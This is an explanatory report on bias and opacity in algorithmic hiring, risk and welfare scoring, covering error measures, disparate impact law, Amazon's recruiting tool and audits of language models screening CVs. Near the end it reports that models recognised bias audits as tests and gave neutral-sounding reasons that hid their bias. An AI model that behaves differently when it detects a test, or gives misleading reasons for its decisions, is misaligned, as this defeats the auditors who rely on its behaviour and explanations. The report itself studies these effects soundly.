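# Bias and opacity in algorithmic hiring, criminal risk assessment and welfare eligibility: the documented cases

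## What are these scores, and what do bias and opacity mean?

Algorithmic scoring uses software to give a person a number, rank or category that guides or determines a decision about them. Employers score job applicants to decide whose CV a recruiter will read. Courts in parts of the United States score defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again or miss a hearing. Benefit agencies in several countries score claimants to choose whom to investigate for fraud, or use software to work out directly who gets paid.

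The two recurring complaints about these systems are bias and opacity. Bias means that the software treats some groups, such as women or Black defendants, worse than others without good reason. Opacity means that affected people, officials or outsiders cannot find out how a score was produced. The two are connected, because it is hard to show that a score is unfair without knowing how it works. Both words also have several meanings, and people arguing about a particular system often mean different things by them.

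### How organisations build and use a score

In hiring, for example, an employer wants software to pick out good applicants, and a developer starts from records of people who applied to the firm or worked there. No record contains an entry for "good", so somebody has to choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict, such as "hired", "stayed a year" or "top quarter of sales". Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, stressed this step to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US job discrimination law. They pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about what makes a good employee, and that each definition can affect different groups differently.

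The developer then chooses inputs, such as degrees, past job titles or years in the last post. A fitting procedure compares the records that carry the label with those that don't, and weights each input by how well it separates the two groups. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is an input and each w is its weight. Finally, the employer sets a threshold, such as 70, and interviews everyone who scores above it. The data don't determine this number, and the employer often bases it on how many interviews it can conduct.

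A program may then reject everyone below a cutoff score, or a recruiter, judge or caseworker may see the score and decide. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, treats the discrimination risks of the two arrangements as similar in many respects. Officials may lack the time or skill to second-guess a computer's recommendation, and following it spares them some of the responsibility. Researchers call the tendency to follow such recommendations automation bias.

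Not every system in this field learns from data in this way. Three kinds recur:

- A statistical model predicts, with weights fitted to past cases. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool was one.
- A fixed-rule system predicts nothing. Programmers turn a statute or an office policy into code, and the code executes it: income above the limit, no payment; document missing by the deadline, case closed. Indiana's automated welfare system worked largely like this.
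- A points-based questionnaire gives each answer a number of points and sorts the total into bands such as low, medium and high. The points may come from statistics, from a committee's judgment or from a bit of both.

The borders leak. COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, combines questionnaire answers with statistical weights.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?*, distinguish software that applies rules people have already made from machine learning that imitates informal human judgment, as in automated essay grading. The two can go wrong in different ways. One can ask who adopted a fixed rule and whether the code follows it faithfully, but nobody adopted the rule in a model's fitted weights, which were derived from records. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor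 and colleagues (2023) go further about models that predict an individual's future. They argue that these systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically, and that everyone should regard them as illegitimate until the developer shows how a given system avoids those flaws. Very few people apply that standard in practice, but it usefully separates whether a score is accurate from whether anyone should be scoring people for this purpose.

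### Counting the errors

Suppose software scores 100 people and flags 35 of them as likely to have some outcome, such as a new arrest. Later it turns out that 40 of the 100 had the outcome, and that 25 of them were among the flagged. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

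The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 40/100, or 40%. The other measures differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The false positive rate looks only at the 60 people who did not have the outcome. The software flagged 10 of them, so the rate is 10/60, about 17%.
- The false negative rate looks only at the 40 people who did. The software missed 15, so the rate is 15/40, or 37.5%.
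- The positive predictive value looks only at the 35 flagged people. The software was right about 25, which gives 25/35, about 71%.

Knowing that the software was right about 75 people out of 100 is not enough for a defendant or a judge. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of people who don't reoffend that the software wrongly flags. When a judge is looking at a flagged defendant, the relevant figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

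Which error hurts the person depends on what a flag leads to. In court or in a fraud check, a flag counts against the person, so false positives hurt the people wrongly flagged. In hiring, a flag usually means an interview, so false negatives hurt the good applicants whom the software passes over. These false negatives are also hard to count, because an employer learns how its recruits turn out but never sees how the people it rejected would have done. Similarly, when a judge jails a defendant, no one can see whether that person would otherwise have stayed out of trouble.

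Calibration is a property of the whole scale, not of one threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if a given value means the same chance of the outcome in each group. For example, if 60% of the men who scored 7 on a calibrated scale were arrested again, so were 60% of the women who scored 7.

Different base rates can keep a score from doing well on all these measures at once. In a second group of 600 people, for example, 120 might have the outcome, a base rate of 20%. With the same error rates as before, the software flags 75 of the 120 correctly and 80 of the other 480 wrongly. The positive predictive value is then 75/155, or about 48%, so a flag is now wrong more often than right. The dispute over COMPAS is largely about which of these comparisons should count, as the law review article *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) describes.

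For every number in the table, "outcome" means the label in the records. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, even a score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will give skewed estimates of crime.

### Where bias comes in

The clearest source of bias is unequal past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using its own earlier admission files. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. The British Medical Journal, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, said the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. Barocas and Selbst give a similar example from hiring. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on its records will learn to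 reject them too.

A badly chosen label can put a group at a disadvantage even when nobody in the past was prejudiced. Suppose a firm defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer staff tend to live further from work and depend on unreliable buses, so they rate worse on this definition however well they do the job. If immigrants are poorer on average, they will rate worse on average too. This can happen even if the model predicts lateness very accurately, because lateness is a poor measure of how well someone works.

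Proxies are inputs that carry information about a protected trait, as a postcode can carry information about race. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. However, Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that when a protected trait does help prediction, a model trained without the obvious proxies will rely on less obvious ones. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* points out that US law bars employers from considering the protected trait when they make decisions about individuals, yet employers can hardly avoid unequal results without considering it.

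Having too little data about a group causes a different kind of failure. A firm that has employed few older workers has few examples of ones who excelled. If their credentials differ from those of successful younger staff, the model will give the older workers' strengths little weight. Coarse inputs, such as the reputation of an applicant's university, make this worse. Reputation is cheap to record but reveals little about skill, and members of some groups attend famous universities less often, so the model more often misjudges able applicants from those groups. More detailed data would help, but it costs more to collect.

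A model trained on a skewed sample can also make later samples more skewed. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another with the same amount of crime, they record more crime there. A department that relies on a model fitted to those records will then send more officers to that neighbourhood.

Finally, people can use a fair score unfairly. For example, a caseworker might phone one claimant to clear up a discrepancy but suspend payments to another with the same fraud score. No check on the model would detect this. This is part of why Narayanan (2025) thinks the search for fair algorithms is misdirected. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that a score's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we have to examine the organisation using it. That seems right as a warning, though error rates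 are still what outsiders can most easily measure.

Defenders of scoring fairly point out that human decision-makers discriminate too. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, accepts that algorithms may do better than people, but notes that the answer depends on whether they are compared with actual human decisions or ideal ones. Barocas and Selbst likewise commended employers who turn to data to fight discrimination. A finding that a score is biased therefore doesn't by itself show that scrapping it would help, because someone also has to measure how the people it replaced made decisions.

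### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

US employment law uses the term "disparate impact" for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. European lawyers call this indirect discrimination. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers.

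Congress wrote a three-step test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt.

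The usual warning sign for the first step is a low impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 men and 21 women. The men's rate is 30% and the women's is 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people.

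The ratio takes no account of qualifications, and it can hide differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is about 0.95, close to parity, even though the second group's rejection rate is double the first's.

The legal test also works better for some sources of bias than for others. A model that predicts badly is hard to defend as job related, but one that predicts well by relying on proxies may pass, since the employer has to show that the model predicts accurately. Barocas and Selbst called such models "too good" and thought existing doctrine handled them poorly.

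In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders responded that the Supreme Court has long enforced the disparate impact provisions without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

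Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Title VII remains in force, so a rejected applicant can still sue over disparate impact, but with less official help in proving it.

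### Four kinds of opacity

An applicant who distrusts a score first has to find out something about it. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three obstacles to this that people tend to lump together.

The most familiar kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company keeps a score's formula confidential to protect it from competitors, or an agency withholds its fraud criteria so that claimants cannot game them. Somebody knows how the score works, and a court or legislature could in principle require them to disclose it.

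Disclosing source code does little for a defendant who lacks the technical knowledge to read it, or for a defence lawyer whose forty other clients leave little time to study it. An expert can help if someone pays for one.

A model can be so complex that even experts struggle to understand it. It may combine thousands of inputs in ways that match no reason a person would give, and its builders may be unable to predict how it will behave on new data. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows warns that screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. Publishing the model's weights would not solve this problem, but varying the inputs and observing how the scores change sometimes reveals more.

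The welfare cases add a fourth kind of opacity, in some ways the most basic, in which nobody tells the person that a score exists. A claimant who receives a letter about missing paperwork or a visit from an investigator has no reason to suspect a model was involved, and so never asks about one. The remedy is to tell people they are being scored, which doesn't require disclosing trade secrets or explaining any mathematics.

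These obstacles are only loosely related to a system's technical sophistication. A one-page, points-based questionnaire is opaque if the vendor keeps the points secret. A fixed-rule benefits system may contain no machine learning and still baffle both the claimant whose payments stop and the clerk who has to explain why.

Hiring, sentencing and welfare became the standard cases partly because people's jobs, time in prison and rent money are at stake. Defendants and claimants also cannot choose a different court or agency. A more practical reason is that these fields produce evidence. Courts record new arrests, benefit agencies face appeals and requests for documents, and US employers have had to consider selection rates by race and sex since the 1970s. Researchers and reporters could therefore check some of these scores against what happened to people, which is much harder for the scores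 used to decide who sees an advertisement.

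## What happened with Amazon's recruiting tool?

In 2014 Amazon set up a team at its engineering office in Edinburgh to build software that would find and rank people worth hiring. The public first heard of the software four years later, when Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Nearly everything outsiders know about the tool still comes from that article.

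### What the tool did

The team grew to around a dozen people. They wanted software that could crawl the web for promising candidates, and they also had it review applicants' CVs. It gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One of Dastin's sources said everyone wanted an engine that would take in 100 CVs and return the top five, whom the company would then hire.

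The team built 500 models, each for a specific kind of job and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data were CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015 the company had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. One source said the models favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The models gave little weight to skills that IT applicants commonly listed, such as the ability to write various kinds of code.

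Amazon edited the programs to treat the gendered terms it had found as neutral, but the sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were almost random. Dastin's sources blamed unspecified problems with the data, but his description of the models suggests one possible cause. If nearly every past applicant could program, then programming did little to separate good applicants from bad ones, and the models would probably have given it little weight. That does little harm when the software scores only people who apply for programming jobs, but when it searches the open web, where most people can't program, it may well recommend someone who can't do the job.

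### How a word comes to stand for sex

An invented example shows how a model can penalise women without being given anyone's sex. Suppose a company has kept 1,000 old CVs, 900 from men and 100 from women. It hired 90 of the men (10%) and 5 of the women (5%). The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's CVs and on none of the men's, and the company hired 2 of those 40 women. A developer deletes the applicants' sex from the records and trains a model to predict who was hired.

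| | Hired | Not hired | Total | Share hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV contains "women's" | 2 | 38 | 40 | 5% |
| CV does not contain it | 93 | 867 | 960 | 9.7% |

The odds of getting a job are the number hired divided by the number not hired. These are 2/38, or about 0.053, for CVs with the word and 93/867, or about 0.107, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.49, so CVs with the word had roughly half the odds of the others.

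A logistic model, one of the standard methods for this kind of prediction, works with the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of being hired) = w₀ + w₁x

Here x is 1 if the CV contains "women's" and 0 if it doesn't. When this is the only input, the best-fitting w₁ is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, about −0.71. The model therefore predicts a 5% chance of success for a CV with the word and 9.7% for a CV without it. If the company interviews from the top of the list, it reaches those 40 women last.

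The word carries no information about ability in this example. Of the 60 women whose CVs lack it, 3 got jobs, which is also 5%. If the developer had left sex in the records, the model would have put a weight of about −0.75 on being a woman and zero on the word. With sex removed, the model penalizes the word instead, because it is the only trace of sex left in the data. The 60 women whose CVs lack the word aren't penalized, because this very simple model can't distinguish them from the men.

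A mostly male set of CVs would not produce this result on its own. If the company had hired 10 of the 100 women, including 4 of the 40, both rows of the table would show 10% and the word's weight would be zero, even though men would still have sent 90% of the CVs. Dastin's explanation, that most of the CVs came from men, is therefore incomplete. Perhaps Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men, or perhaps the models predicted something other than who got hired. Dastin did not report what the team trained the models to predict.

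Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, assumed that the software looked for CVs resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. Such a model would mark down CVs containing the word "women's" because few of those engineers had it on theirs, even if Amazon's recruiters had treated every woman fairly. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) went further and described the machine as being as prejudiced as the people it replaced. That may be true, but the Reuters report does not establish that Amazon's recruiters were prejudiced.

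Chance could also have played a part. If the company in the example had hired two more of the 40 women, the word's weight would have been about +0.04 instead of −0.71. Amazon's team split its data across 500 models with some 50,000 terms each, so many of the weights probably depended on only a few people. This would also help explain why the recommendations looked random.

### Why deleting the word is not enough

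Suppose the developer notices the penalty and deletes "women's" from every CV. If 20 of the 100 women went to a women's college and 1 of those 20 got a job, the college's name, taken on its own, gets a weight of about −0.70, nearly the same as the deleted word's.

The developer can delete the college too, but verbs are harder to spot. Suppose "executed" appears on 540 of the men's CVs and only 20 of the women's, and within each sex it makes no difference to who gets hired. It still gets a weight of about +0.09, because a CV containing it is more likely to be a man's. A weight that small wouldn't look suspicious in a list, but many such weights can add up in a model with thousands of terms.

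In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) found much the same pattern in real CVs, using a set of 709,000 from applicants to eight US technology firms. They paired men's and women's CVs with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a model couldn't identify women by occupation alone. They then removed names, email addresses, hobbies and a list of gendered words that included "womens", and trained models to guess each applicant's sex from what remained.

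Given a man's CV and a woman's, a simple model based on word counts correctly identified which was the man's about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more advanced language model was right 82% of the time. Its most telling terms for women included "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, and "Grace" and "Hopper", presumably from the computer scientist Grace Hopper, who has a large conference for women in computing named after her. For men they included "eagle" and "scout". The 20 verbs most typical of men did not include "executed" or "captured", although these were different firms, and the detail about Amazon's verbs came from only one person.

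Parasurama and Sedoc then kept deleting terms. They could lower the advanced sex-guessing model's score to about 70% without hurting a second model that predicted which applicants would get a callback. After they removed the 40,000 most telling terms, the sex-guessing model was close to chance, but by then the callback model was useless. Even these figures probably overstate how well deletion works, because the researchers didn't retrain the sex-guessing model after each round, and a retrained model might have found new clues in the remaining words.

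Software that writes CVs can add its own clues to an applicant's gender. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had several language models write German CVs from the same 30 anonymous profiles, changing only the name. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered word endings. On the same measure, a simple classifier still scored 90% for CVs by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 91.5% for those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was that the models more often called women *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist.

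As Leininger and colleagues point out, recovering someone's sex from a CV doesn't show that an employer discriminates. A screening model will use clues to sex only if they help it predict its label. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, trained a conventional model on hiring outcomes at a Fortune 500 company, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Compared with the company's human recruiters, the model would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4% to 4.2%, but raised women's share.

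One possible reason is that this model learned to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them, rather than which applicants recruiters would choose to interview. If recruiters had been holding women to a higher standard when choosing whom to interview, the women they chose would have done well in the interviews, and the model would have learned to favour women. So a model trained on past hiring can inherit its inequalities, but which groups lose out depends on what the model is trained to predict and where in the process the unequal treatment happened.

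### How strong is the evidence?

The Reuters account relies on five anonymous sources. Nobody has published the models, the training data, an internal document or any error rates. It is hard to say how many sources support each detail, since Dastin attributes the star ratings to "some of the people" and the verbs to one.

Still, the central claim seems likely to be true. The sources knew the project closely, this kind of model can easily produce the penalty they described, and Amazon did not deny it. In the first version of the story, which Arab News reprinted as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), the company declined to comment on the tool and spoke of its commitment to diversity. By the final version, Amazon had added one sentence, saying that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates".

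Dastin's sources told him that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Axios presented Amazon's statement as a denial of this, but Dastin noted that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true if recruiters used the list to decide whom to approach and then judged those people in the usual way, and if Amazon counts only the judging as evaluation. In that case, a woman the tool ranked low might never have heard from a recruiter. The trade magazine Recruiter wrote in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) that it understood the project never got beyond a trial phase and never returned strong candidates, but it gave no source.

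Nobody can tell from the reporting how many women lost a job because of the tool, or whether any did. An estimate would require the number of people the tool scored, the number of its lists that recruiters acted on, and the size of the penalty. Dastin's sources didn't say whether the word "women's" lowered a candidate's rating by a fraction of a star or by several stars. There are also no selection rates for men and women, so no one can calculate an impact ratio.

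A lawsuit might have forced some of these figures into the open. Goodman explained why such suits are very rare: someone who never got an interview can hardly identify the practice that led to her rejection. (The later case against Workday, which sells screening software, is an exception.)

Many people know the case only from retellings, which tend to simplify it. Goodman wrote that Amazon dropped the project after a year, when the bias became clear. Dastin reported that the company found the bias in 2015, tried to fix it and gave up by the start of 2017, partly because the tool was generally useless.

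### What Amazon did next

Amazon kept a much reduced version of the software for routine tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, according to one of Dastin's sources. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Amazon later returned to automated screening. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022) described a leaked 2021 memo, obtained by the news site Recode, about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. The tool compared applicants' CVs with those of high-performing employees and sent the best matches to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. According to the memo, the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". ERE pointed out that bias in earlier human hiring could carry over into a tool like this.

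In a post on its website, Amazon has since confirmed that for some roles machine learning moves candidates forward before a recruiter reads their CVs, and that recruiters review everyone else. This is less harsh than automatic rejection, but it may not help the remaining candidates much if the fast-tracked ones fill the available places. The company says it monitors whether its tools produce comparable outcomes across gender and race. In a more recent post, Amazon reported that candidates who reach an interview through its matching technology are 24% more likely to get a positive result from the first round. Neither post gives separate figures for women and men.

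## Do language models that screen CVs discriminate?

Unlike Amazon's tool, many newer screening tools rely on large language models, which learn from large amounts of general text and can assess a CV without any records from the employer. A recruiter can paste in a job advert and a CV and ask whether to interview the person. Nobody has to choose a label such as "hired" for the model to predict, so any bias comes instead from the text the model learned from, the later training in which developers shape its answers, or the wording of the request.

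Researchers usually test for this bias with a correspondence audit, a method economists use on human employers. They write applications that match except for a signal of race or sex, normally the name, and compare the responses. Because the applicants are invented, real differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in responses.

### What employers do

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and tried to send each job four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names than for those with white names.

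The racial gap varied a lot between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), by the same researchers, graded 97 of the companies. The five with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven with the best grade had very small gaps.

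The four-fifths rule would not flag most of this discrimination. A gap of 2.1 percentage points around a contact rate of 24% gives an impact ratio of about 0.92, and even the worst-graded companies have a ratio of about 0.82. Both are above the rule's 0.8 threshold, although these employers were treating equally qualified applicants differently by race.

A newer audit, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), found a similar average gap. White men got callbacks about 15% of the time, and the rate for Black men was 13% lower, or about 2 percentage points. The gap was much wider in management jobs, where Black men got 72 callbacks for every 100 that went to white men.

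### The audit of fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a version of the Kline experiment with language models in place of employers. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. They gave each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

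The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. The answer was yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs, and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues compared this with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they describe as an estimate within employers and occupations. Kline and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points as their main result, and by that measure GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as the employers.

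Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The table gives the callback rate for white names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points, for the twelve models whose figures Gao and colleagues discuss individually.

| Model | Race gap |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (no clear gap) |
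| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 |

The gaps for Gemini and Grok are weak evidence, since neither survives a correction for testing fourteen models at once.

The results for sex followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen of the models, each on 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

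Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models less prejudiced overcorrected at first and later brought them closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their comparison has only one "before" model. The task also gave the models little information. They saw the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, but no description of the work, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

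### Why other studies find other patterns

Testing race and sex separately can hide a bias that affects only one combination of them. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned names, work histories and skills. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. A Black name therefore lowered a man's score by 0.30 points but raised a woman's by about 0.16. Averaged over both sexes, a Black name lowered scores by only 0.07 points.

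Score differences of a fraction of a point can still matter near a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of these candidates pass. Compared with similar white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, while white women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The researchers later extended the study to five models in *PNAS Nexus*. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most gave lower scores to Black men.

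GPT-3.5 favoured women in one large experiment and men in another. An and colleagues asked the model for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The CVs, jobs and names also differed, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Nobody has worked out which of these differences mattered.

Changing only the question can reverse the direction of a model's gender bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked a set of older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, three questions about the same CVs. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But most of them proposed lower pay for women, with a gap of under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined.

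In a much-quoted earlier study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a different kind of software, embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can rank CVs by how close they are to a job description. The models favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* adds that they favoured Black names in 8.6% of tests and that the remaining 6.3% were even. The 85.1% measures how often white names were favoured, not by how much, so it can't be compared with a callback gap of 2 points, though people often quote the two kinds of figure side by side.

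Adding realistic detail to the request can also bring out a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate left almost no gap in interview rates between groups. They then added a company's name, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same warnings against bias, gaps of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

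Removing names from CVs didn't stop the models from discriminating. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black or a mostly white university, and the models treated the two groups differently. The reasons the models wrote for their decisions sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias.

Changing the models' internal calculations did help. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over texts about each of two groups, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or sex. While the model was reading a CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually cut the gap to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

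The wording of the job advert can also affect how models rate women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. Women averaged 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's scores barely changed.

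In the same study, Black candidates' scores averaged 8.45 when adverts stressed equal opportunity and 6.25 when they asked for "seamless cultural fit", a drop of 2.20 points. White candidates' scores dropped by only 1.00, from 7.16 to 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on candidates who aren't white, but across the six models white candidates had the lower average under both kinds of advert. One model, Mistral, favoured white candidates when the advert stressed cultural fit. These effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the models were given no information about the candidates except their race or sex.

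Finally, an audit's findings can depend on what it compares a name with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used CVs without names as the baseline and found that some models marked down named CVs whatever race the name suggested, while others marked them up. An audit that only compares white names with Black names would miss this. In *FAIRE* (2025), racial gaps were most noticeable on subjective criteria such as cultural fit.

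### How much of the result comes from the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how the design of a bias test affects its result. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, invented applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The models judged the same applications by rating them from 1 to 5, answering yes or no, and ranking them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups in advance. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would make about two of these look like bias. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the 36 gaps was statistically significant.

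For jobs, about 56% of candidates were shortlisted in the yes-or-no decisions, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. On the five-point rating scale, Black names scored 0.05 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than race or sex, but its effect is clearly not negligible.

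The models could also recognise an obvious test. When four candidates had identical applications except for names that suggested different races, or except for a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models always ranked them as equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Correspondence audits are convincing because the applications are identical, but comparing identical applications side by side reveals no preference in these models. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications of varying quality, which the models seldom identified as a test.

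The researchers also caught an error of their own. In one follow-up, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the applications given those names in the subsample were weaker on average. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found an even stronger effect of order, but in the opposite direction. They showed four models pairs of CVs in which one was clearly better. All four chose the better CV more often when it came second. When the weaker CV came second, two of the models chose it more often than the better one.

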